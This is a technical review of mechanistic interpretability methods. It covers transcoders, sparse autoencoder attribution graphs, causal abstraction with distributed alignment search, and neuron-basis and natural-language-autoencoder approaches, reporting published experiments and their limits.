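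Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from errors, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors.

| Graph built from | Completeness | Replacement score | Average path length |
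|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The two kinds of transcoder explain almost the same share of each node's input, but the unexplained share grows with each step along a path. If 80% is explained at each step, about 60% is still explained after 2.3 steps, while at 78% per step, about 40% is still explained after 3.7. Shorter paths can therefore account for most of the CLT's advantage in the replacement score. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they are evidence of faithfulness only if the model's own paths are equally short.

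The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model will predict "Sally" next. The graph shows that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

To look for differences in mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues deleted each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Some of this agreement is expected because, as they point out, deleting a feature with attention frozen will almost always confirm its direct edges. The informative part of the test is whether the effect continues to features further along.

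In a more general test, they made the same changes in both models and compared how the models responded. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better and agree with the original model more often, but the responses became less accurate as dictionaries grew, slightly in direction and much more in size.

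### Shortcuts across layers

Ameisen and colleagues describe one case in which a CLT may have skipped steps. The model must name the country that goes with Copenhagen, given Zagreb and Croatia as an example. In the graph from one transcoder per layer, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. In the CLT's graph, the Copenhagen features are in layer 1 and the reinforcement is absent. If the original model does use this reinforcement, the CLT has the wrong mechanism.

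The CLT's sparsity penalty can favor such shortcuts. For a feature with coefficient a, it is

λ tanh(c‖W‖a)

where ‖W‖ is the length of the feature's decoder directions for all layers, joined into one long vector. Suppose one layer of a model turns "Copenhagen" into "Denmark", and a later layer turns "Denmark" into "krone". A faithful CLT needs two features. If each has a coefficient of 1 and a decoder of length 1, and c is 1, they cost 2 × tanh(1), or 1.52 times λ. A single Copenhagen feature could write "Denmark" at the first layer and "krone" at the later one. The length of its joined decoder is √2, so it costs only 0.89 times λ, and its reconstruction is just as good.

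The CLT would still need a feature that maps "Denmark" to "krone" for other texts, and that feature would have to stay off when the text mentions Copenhagen. This is feature absorption again, spread over two layers. Removing "Denmark" from the residual stream between the two layers would reveal the difference, because the original model would no longer produce "krone" but the replacement still would.

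Evidence that trained CLTs do this is still indirect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in two public CLTs, for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron of the original model. The correlations were between −0.59 and −0.93, depending on the layer and model. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combined neurons from several layers would not resemble a single neuron either.

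Researchers can also vary how they test the replacement. They can replace one layer or all of them, and can give later transcoders either clean activations or ones containing errors from earlier layers. If a replacement followed the model's own steps closely, its quality should not depend much on these choices. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced all four MLPs of a small language model with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders, using several training objectives and several tests. They report that both kinds overfit to their training objective, which is a reason for caution about transcoders in general, not only cross-layer ones.

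### A toy layer that computes absolute values

A transcoder can take a shortcut even within a single layer. Olah shows this with a layer that returns the absolute value of each number it receives, which two ReLU neurons per number do exactly:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Most of the inputs are zero, and the rest are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...], appear 5% of the time. The layer treats p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it, of the form

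y += p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

For example, take λ = 1 and b = 2. For the input p, the dot product p·x is 3, so the feature has a coefficient of 1 and returns p, the correct answer. On other inputs, the feature fires only if the first three numbers are all positive and add up to more than 2, which is rare.

The ordinary solution needs three active features on p, one for each 1, while the special feature produces the same output by itself. If p makes up 5% of inputs, this saves an average of 0.1 active features per input. The three ordinary features must then stay off on p, and Olah found that they had rotated to do so. For example, encoder weights of (1, −0.5, −0.5) would keep the first feature off, since they give zero on p but still return x₁ when the other two numbers are zero. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determined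 whether special features formed.

The reconstruction error on p does not reveal the problem, but the Jacobian does. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the real layer raises only the first output. The special feature raises all three. For the first three numbers, the two Jacobians at p are

| Real layer | Special feature |
|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the Jacobians, ‖J_MLP − J_T‖², where J_T is the transcoder's. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive in a large model. A cheaper method picks a random direction v and compares J_MLP v with J_T v, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

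With this penalty, the special feature disappeared, although the ordinary features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated. A transcoder could also exploit the training objective by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These would change the Jacobian a lot while barely firing, so they would incur little L1 penalty. Olah found that a tanh penalty, which depends less on the size of a coefficient, helped considerably.

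Olah does not aim for an exact match in real models, because of superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, then when the feature is active, the layer's Jacobian should have one strong component for it and nine weak ones for the other things. A transcoder need not reproduce the weak components. Olah presents all of these results as preliminary.

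### Real transcoders and the model's own neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies the Jacobian test to public transcoders. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. Side effects of superposition could lower this number, so it does not by itself show that the transcoder is unfaithful.

Some transcoder features are close copies of individual neurons. In the paper, a feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder weights and decoder direction both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Neurons in these models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so each is counted as two units. Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as the other features. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they made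 up 58% to 83% of all feature activations.

A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of one simple matrix per active feature, so the paper could test the two groups separately. The neuron features alone matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as the whole transcoder did, at about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Neuron features have an advantage in this test because the MLP's own Jacobian is a sum over neurons. But the remaining features, added together, should also have matched it if they had correctly combined many neurons.

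Two other results suggest that the remaining features are partly arbitrary. First, when TopK transcoders were retrained with a new random seed, most of the features that recurred were neuron features, for example 7,600 out of 9,800 in a dictionary of about 32,000. In a dictionary of a million features, only 22,000 recurred, not many more than the layer's 20,480 neurons counted by sign. Second, the other features stayed fairly close to their random starting weights, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while neuron features kept almost no similarity to theirs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the features that still fired had moved substantially from their starting weights, whether or not they resembled neurons.

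If neurons carry most of the faithful structure, the transcoder may be unnecessary. The experimenters kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero. Without further training, this changed the model's output more than a transcoder did, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. After the experimenters trained one linear map to correct the layer's output, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, but still a much larger reconstruction error. The comparison is biased toward the neurons because the map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence. It still shows that much of the transcoders' improvement in reconstruction has little effect on the model's predictions.

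Transcoders did represent some things that neurons don't. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase 76% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. It is unknown whether the model uses these phrases as units. For addition, the evidence suggests that the model's units are neurons. Earlier work traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Most of the transcoder features that wrote to the same outputs were copies of those neurons, and removing the copies' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

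Bushnaq and colleagues stay even closer to the original model by splitting each of its weight matrices into a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They train these parts so that few are needed on any input, and so that the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination without disrupting the output, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. A part made specially for one repeated input would fail this test, because leaving it on for other inputs would disrupt the output.

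The method has so far been applied to a model with 67 million parameters. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas larger transcoders used more features. Randomly weakening the unneeded parts raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached 27% of the way through its training. The most harmful combinations still made the model fail, with a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such a combination and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a faithful decomposition should resist every such search, but they have not settled how much it should resist.

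### When an intervention changes which features fire

An attribution graph can also be wrong because it leaves out inactive features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied graphs that connect TopK SAEs on successive layers. These graphs use derivatives to predict how a change in one feature will change the encoder's sums at the next layer, but they apply the predicted changes only to features that were already active. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest sums, so a small change can replace an active feature with a previously inactive one.

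Take an SAE with three perpendicular directions and k = 2, whose encoder reads each coordinate directly. An intervention at the layer before changes each coordinate by only 0.1:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3.0, 1.0, 0.9) | (2.9, 0.9, 1.0) |
| Code | (3.0, 1.0, 0) | (2.9, 0, 1.0) |
| Reconstruction error | (0, 0, 0.9) | (0, 0.9, 0) |

The usual graph keeps the first two features and predicts the code (2.9, 0.9, 0). It misses almost the entire change in the code, even though its predictions for the three sums are exactly right. Li's margin graph adds the predicted changes to all the sums and then selects the k largest again, which gives the correct code here. A feature's margin is how far its sum must move before the selection changes. Li proves that the margin graph is exact whenever the block between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention.

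In five public pairs of SAEs for Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

Li measured each prediction's error relative to the size of the true change, so predicting no change scores 1. For the SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error after zeroing a feature was 0.739 for the usual graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, the median errors were 0.075 and 0.022, respectively. Selection matters much less for the ReLU SAEs because a ReLU coefficient grows gradually from zero, while a TopK coefficient jumps from zero to the cutoff. JumpReLU features, which Ameisen and colleagues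 use in their CLTs, also jump when they cross their thresholds, but Li did not measure a JumpReLU pair.

### Carrying an intervention back to the activations

A better prediction of the code did not give a better prediction of the model's output. Li tested this on subject-verb agreement, using the same two Pythia-70M SAEs. Li replaced the real code at layer 4 with each graph's prediction, kept the reconstruction error at its value from before the intervention, and ran the rest of the model as usual. Over 4,893 interventions, Li compared the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb with the change the intervention actually caused. The average error was 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

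The three-feature example shows how this can happen. After the intervention, the activation is (2.9, 0.9, 1.0). Decoding the correct code and adding the old error gives

(2.9, 0, 1.0) + (0, 0, 0.9) = (2.9, 0, 1.9)

which counts the third feature almost twice and loses the second. The usual graph's wrong code gives

(2.9, 0.9, 0) + (0, 0, 0.9) = (2.9, 0.9, 0.9)

which is off by only 0.1. When a feature drops out of the code, its content moves into the reconstruction error, and when a feature enters, its content moves out. The code and the error therefore have to change together. In the five pairs, the features that entered or left decoded to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation, at the median, and the change in the error canceled the excess. Even a perfect prediction of the code would fail if the researcher kept the old error.

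The same problem builds up over several layers. Li predicted the effect of an intervention across two blocks by decoding the predicted code at the middle layer and passing the result on. The error in the final code was 0.884 with the usual graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, which is no better than predicting no change. Carrying the change through both blocks as a vector in the residual stream and encoding it only at the end reduced the error to 0.053. Someone who only wants the new coefficients can run the model again and encode the result. For 48 interventions on a graphics processor, this took less than a third as long as using the margin graph.

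Selection also makes graphs from different training runs look less alike than they are. Li trained SAEs from six random seeds and rebuilt each run's graph from another's, writing each feature of the first as a combination of a few features of the second. Using all of the second run's features recovered 85% of the graph's squared size, but using only those that fired recovered 47%. Restoring the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of that difference, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Much of what seemed to be missing from the second run's graph was therefore in features that had narrowly missed selection.

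## Is a translation that loses nothing therefore faithful?

A translation can lose nothing and still misdescribe how a model works. The errors that SAEs and transcoders leave are therefore not the only possible reason their features can be wrong. Rotating an activation or passing it through some other invertible map loses nothing, but the resulting variables may be ones that the network never uses. Reading off the network's own neurons also loses nothing, and it avoids this problem because neurons are part of the network, but they help only if people can understand them.

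### Rotate, swap and rotate back

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly summarizes a more complicated system, such as a neural network. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network's activations. If the match is right, changing a variable changes the algorithm's output in the same way that changing the corresponding activations changes the network's output.

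Experimenters usually make such a change with an interchange intervention. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. They then rerun it on the base, replacing part of an activation with its value from the source run, and do the same with the matching variable in the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which the network then gives the same answer as the algorithm.

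Researchers at first assumed that each variable had its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, dropped this assumption. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), rotates both activations with a matrix R, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

h′ = R⁻¹ swap(R h_base, R h_source)

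Without a swap, R⁻¹R h_base equals h_base, so the rotation itself loses nothing. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R to make the outputs after each swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network of two neurons that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1:

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

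The network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. The algorithm stores x1 and x2 in separate variables and then computes x1 AND x2. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the algorithm's first variable from source to base gives 1 AND 1, which is true. But copying h1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2 as separate coordinates. Copying the first of these gives (1, 1), which becomes (0.60, 1.28) when the rotation is reapplied, and the network outputs "true". Over all 16 pairs of base and source, copying h1 gives the right answer 15 times, and copying the rotated coordinate gives it every time.

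DAS also found perfect matches on larger problems. One network computed whether (w = x) = (y = z), and its IIA was 100% with an algorithm that first computes the two inner equalities. IIA was also 100% for a language model that classified whether one sentence entails another. The sentences differed in one word, and the algorithm had a single variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

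But the language model's perfect score was misleading. Geiger and colleagues found that the coordinates for the entailment variable could be split into two representations, one for each word. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the swap works even if the network has not yet computed that relation. They found no such split in the equality network, which does seem to represent the two equalities themselves.

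### The right effect for the wrong reason

DAS can also find a direction that has the predicted effect even though the network does not normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda, 2024) calls this an interpretability illusion. Such a direction has two parts. One part carries the variable, but later layers ignore it. Later layers respond to the other part, but it normally stays constant.

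For example, suppose that an input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and that the output is 2h2 + h3. The network uses the third coordinate, because the second is always zero and the output does not depend on the first. If x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, swapping only the component along the diagonal between the first two axes adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x had been copied from the source. Swapping either the first or the second coordinate alone leaves the output at 1.

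Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in language models, in both the indirect-object task and factual recall. One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore, then repeat the swap. In the example, the effect then disappears.

In a reply that Geiger also co-wrote, Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute the word "illusion". They argue that even sensible, desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, so the test can reject good ones. They also attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, no input to the example network produces the activation (3, 2, 1). A high IIA shows that a direction can control the output, but showing that the network normally uses that direction takes further tests.

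### Any algorithm for any network

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation, or even a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any invertible map. They prove that some map of this kind then matches any algorithm to any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
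2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network and the algorithm solve the same task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though the third can fail in theory if a language model's output layer is so narrow that some tokens can never be the most likely one.

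An example with four inputs is enough to show how the proof works. Suppose a network must compute whether two bits, p and q, differ. By the layer under study, it has already computed the answer and stored it in the first coordinate of the activation. The second coordinate is a leftover copy of p, and the later layers read only the first. The proposed algorithm instead stores p and compares it with q afterwards. An invertible map can move the four activations as follows.

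| Input (p, q) | Activation | After the map | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the algorithm takes p = 1 from the source and q = 1 from the base, so it outputs 0. In the network, swapping the first mapped coordinate gives (1, 1). The inverse map turns this into the activation (0, 1), and the later layers output 0. The two outputs also match for every other pair, so the IIA is 100%. However, the inverse map compares p with q, and the later layers never do.

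No linear map could move the activations this way. Since (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), a linear map would have to send it to (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (1, 2), not to (1, 0).

Other algorithms need one more step. Suppose the algorithm stores p AND q, and outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1 and the stored value is 0. A swap can combine a stored value of 1 with the base (0, 1), a combination that no input produces. The algorithm then outputs 0, so the inverse map can send the combination to any unused activation that makes the network output 0, such as (0, 2). The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

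### Near-perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem says that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as maps. Each layer of such a network splits its input into two halves, x1 and x2, and computes

y1 = x1 + F(x2)

y2 = x2 + G(y1)

Subtracting G(y1) from y2 gives back x2, and subtracting F(x2) from y1 then gives back x1. This works for any functions F and G, so the map can be very complicated and still lose nothing.

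They first repeated the equality experiment on a network with three layers. With rotations, the IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. This suggests that the two equalities are easiest to find earlier in the network. With reversible networks, however, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% even on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

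No kind of map worked for one algorithm, which copies the first input and does all the comparisons later. Its IIA stayed near 50% throughout. Further experiments suggested that the reversible networks were too small for this case, so the maps that can be learned in practice are more limited than those the theorem allows.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But on untrained models with random weights, reversible networks reached an IIA of 100% at every size.

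Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer reversible network had a nearly perfect IIA the whole time. A rotation's IIA roughly tracked the model's accuracy and came close to the network's only at the end.

The untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them. Their activations still distinguish the prompts, and a flexible map can learn the task from those differences. The map may generalize poorly, since the IIA was low when the names in the test set did not appear in the training set. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, because a held-out set with the same names would not have revealed the problem.

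### Restricting the map

Researchers can respond by limiting the map or by weighing its accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant features linearly. Their results give some support to this, since the rotation's score rose as the model learned the task. But they could not turn that intuition into a formal argument. The rotation also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

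In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) objects to the assumption behind linear maps. If directions stand for concepts, a longer vector should mean more of the same concept, and the sum of two vectors should combine their concepts. But Hewitt trained one steering vector that makes a language model do a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward one task but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third.

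Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments show that models can process directions very nonlinearly, but not that they process their usual features like this. Hewitt expects this objection and asks critics to define which directions count as natural. That is a fair request, but the experiments don't rule out that many directions are close to linear in ordinary use, which Hewitt accepts.

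The alternative is to weigh accuracy against complexity, as researchers have done with probes. A large probe can memorize the answers instead of finding information that the model uses. Proposed remedies include controlling for how much a probe can memorize, measuring how long a description it needs, and plotting its accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on a solution, and offer no rule of their own for how much extra accuracy should justify a more complex map.

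A comparison with random networks avoids part of the problem. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue for testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signals related to social emotions in a dead salmon. They point out that probes, SAEs and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. By this standard, a map should be judged by how much better it does on the trained network than on a random one. The difference is close to zero for the eight-layer map on Pythia and substantial for the rotation.

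### Recovering the prompt

The theorem's second assumption is that activations lose no information about the input, and transformers appear to meet it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer gives different prompts different activations with probability 1 over the random starting weights. They also show that a finite amount of training preserves this property. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers before training.

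The proof starts with two fixed prompts and considers how the difference between their activations depends on the weights. This difference is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations rules out the first case. Because all pairs of prompts can be listed one by one, the probability that any pair has identical activations is also zero.

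Nikolaou and colleagues compared billions of pairs of activations in six language models and found no collisions. They also give a method for recovering the prompt from left to right, by trying tokens at each position until one produces the observed activation. The proofs assume that activations are exact real numbers, so they do not rule out collisions caused by rounding.

Being able to recover the prompt from an activation does not guarantee that its features are readable. In the four-input example, the activation determines q exactly, since q is 1 when the two coordinates differ. But no weighted sum of the coordinates can separate the inputs with q = 1 from those with q = 0, and the later layers do not use q. A transformer with random weights also preserves its prompts, without having learned any features. The proof also gives no minimum distance between two activations, so a difference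 could be too small to matter to later layers.

Preserving the input also makes causal abstraction easier to satisfy. A flexible map can compute any variable of any algorithm from an activation that still identifies the whole input. If the layer in the example had kept only the answer, the map could not have separated p from q.

### The network's own neurons

An MLP layer's output is the sum of each neuron's activation times that neuron's fixed output vector, plus any bias. The list of neuron activations is therefore an exact translation that needs no training. It is also mechanistically faithful, because the network computes these numbers and uses them to produce the output. But this does not show that people can understand the neurons.

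Early results for neurons were discouraging. When Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in a small model for interpretability, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In the small equality network, Sutter and colleagues generally got their worst results when they matched variables directly to neurons. But several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons in newer language models are much easier to understand. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons form as sparse a basis as SAE features, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons controls subject-verb agreement.

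In October 2026, Cammarata made the broadest case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover some of the best-known polysemantic neurons. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

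Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things. A neuron may instead grow from one use into related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains the sequence "iy". Cammarata also retrained the vision model Inception v1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. The share of easily understood neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

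The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata presents the figure as a rough guide and the essay as a working hypothesis.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion study from November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in more detail on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron to fire and which later ones used its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" by function, not only by topic. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the others.

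*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study also from November 2026, looks at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. It found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. An automated description based on those inputs did not mention the name.

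In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were spread over many neurons, so making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. However, most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

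These results depend on the J-lens, a linear map that translates an output vector into tokens. Researchers obtain it by averaging Jacobians over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and propose a version that discards the worst ones. A concept the lens cannot express in tokens could also go unnoticed, which would make the 1% figure too low.

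### Pruning the neurons

The full list of neuron activations is exact but very long, and shortening it introduces error. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Braun and colleagues' ordinary SAE for a single layer of GPT-2 small raised the loss by 4.6%, although the models and texts were different.

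Tigges and colleagues did not prune the shared expert that processes every token in each layer. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that about 18% of the active neurons remain once the shared expert is counted. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to hold the increase in loss to 2.9%.

The group then applied the same limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them:

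| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Even so, nobody can read 286,000 neurons to understand one token. Arora and colleagues found a circuit of only 100 neurons, but it explains a single grammatical choice, while the numbers in the table are for preserving the model's predictions in general. Neurons may therefore be better for answering narrow questions than for fully explaining what a model is doing.

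Some of the apparent order may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the experts' neurons respond to few distinct tokens, mainly because the router has already sorted the tokens. When the group sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not tested this in the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

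### Describing the neurons

Replacing activations with verbal descriptions loses more. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. Using these descriptions, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. This was a fairly easy test, because the alternatives were random texts.

A harder test uses the description to simulate the neuron's activation at each token. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and simulated activations can repair some of the damage. They repaired only 73% of what could be repaired, even though the test was limited to strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions are not just summaries of known examples.

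The results might not carry over to unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's conclusions are based on, and suggests testing gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. This matters because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behavior that does not appear on ordinary texts.

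There is also evidence that one neuron can hold several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits each neuron's weights into several channels, each for a distinct concept. The method compares the weights with the model's vocabulary and rotates them until a few tokens stand out. It needs no text and does not run the model, so by itself it cannot show how often the channels matter in practice. The results could be compatible with Goodfire's if most neurons use one channel far more than the others.

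Neurons perform about as well in practical work as one would expect of units that weren't trained for it. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons selected to detect harmful text did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

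### Back in the residual stream

Neurons exactly describe what an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, but not the stream itself. If each layer has four neurons per dimension of the stream, 30 layers have 120 per dimension. Their contributions all add up in the same vector, along with those of the attention layers, which have no such neurons. Linear algebra alone cannot recover the neurons' activations from that vector. The prompt may still determine them, but finding them from the prompt means running the model again.

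Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition belongs in the residual stream, which needs much more compression because it has to carry information from many layers in a limited number of dimensions. On this view, superposition in the neurons too would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also points out that Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition of a small model found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If this is right, neurons could be good units for describing a computation, but anyone starting from a residual stream activation would still need a dictionary or some other learned translation.

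## Can activations be translated into sentences and back?

A pair of language models can translate activations into sentences and back while preserving roughly 60% to 80% of their variance. The sentences usually get the topic of the input right, but many of their specific claims are false. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but the text can still be false.

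### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA does the same job as an SAE, but uses a few short paragraphs of English instead of a list of coefficients.

The first half, the verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The rescaled activation replaces that token's starting vector, and the verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second half, the reconstructor, is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente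 and colleagues scale every activation to length one, so the round trip recovers an activation's direction but not its length.

Training unmodified copies of the model works badly, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes summaries of the features it guesses a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This usually raises the variance explained to 0.3–0.4.

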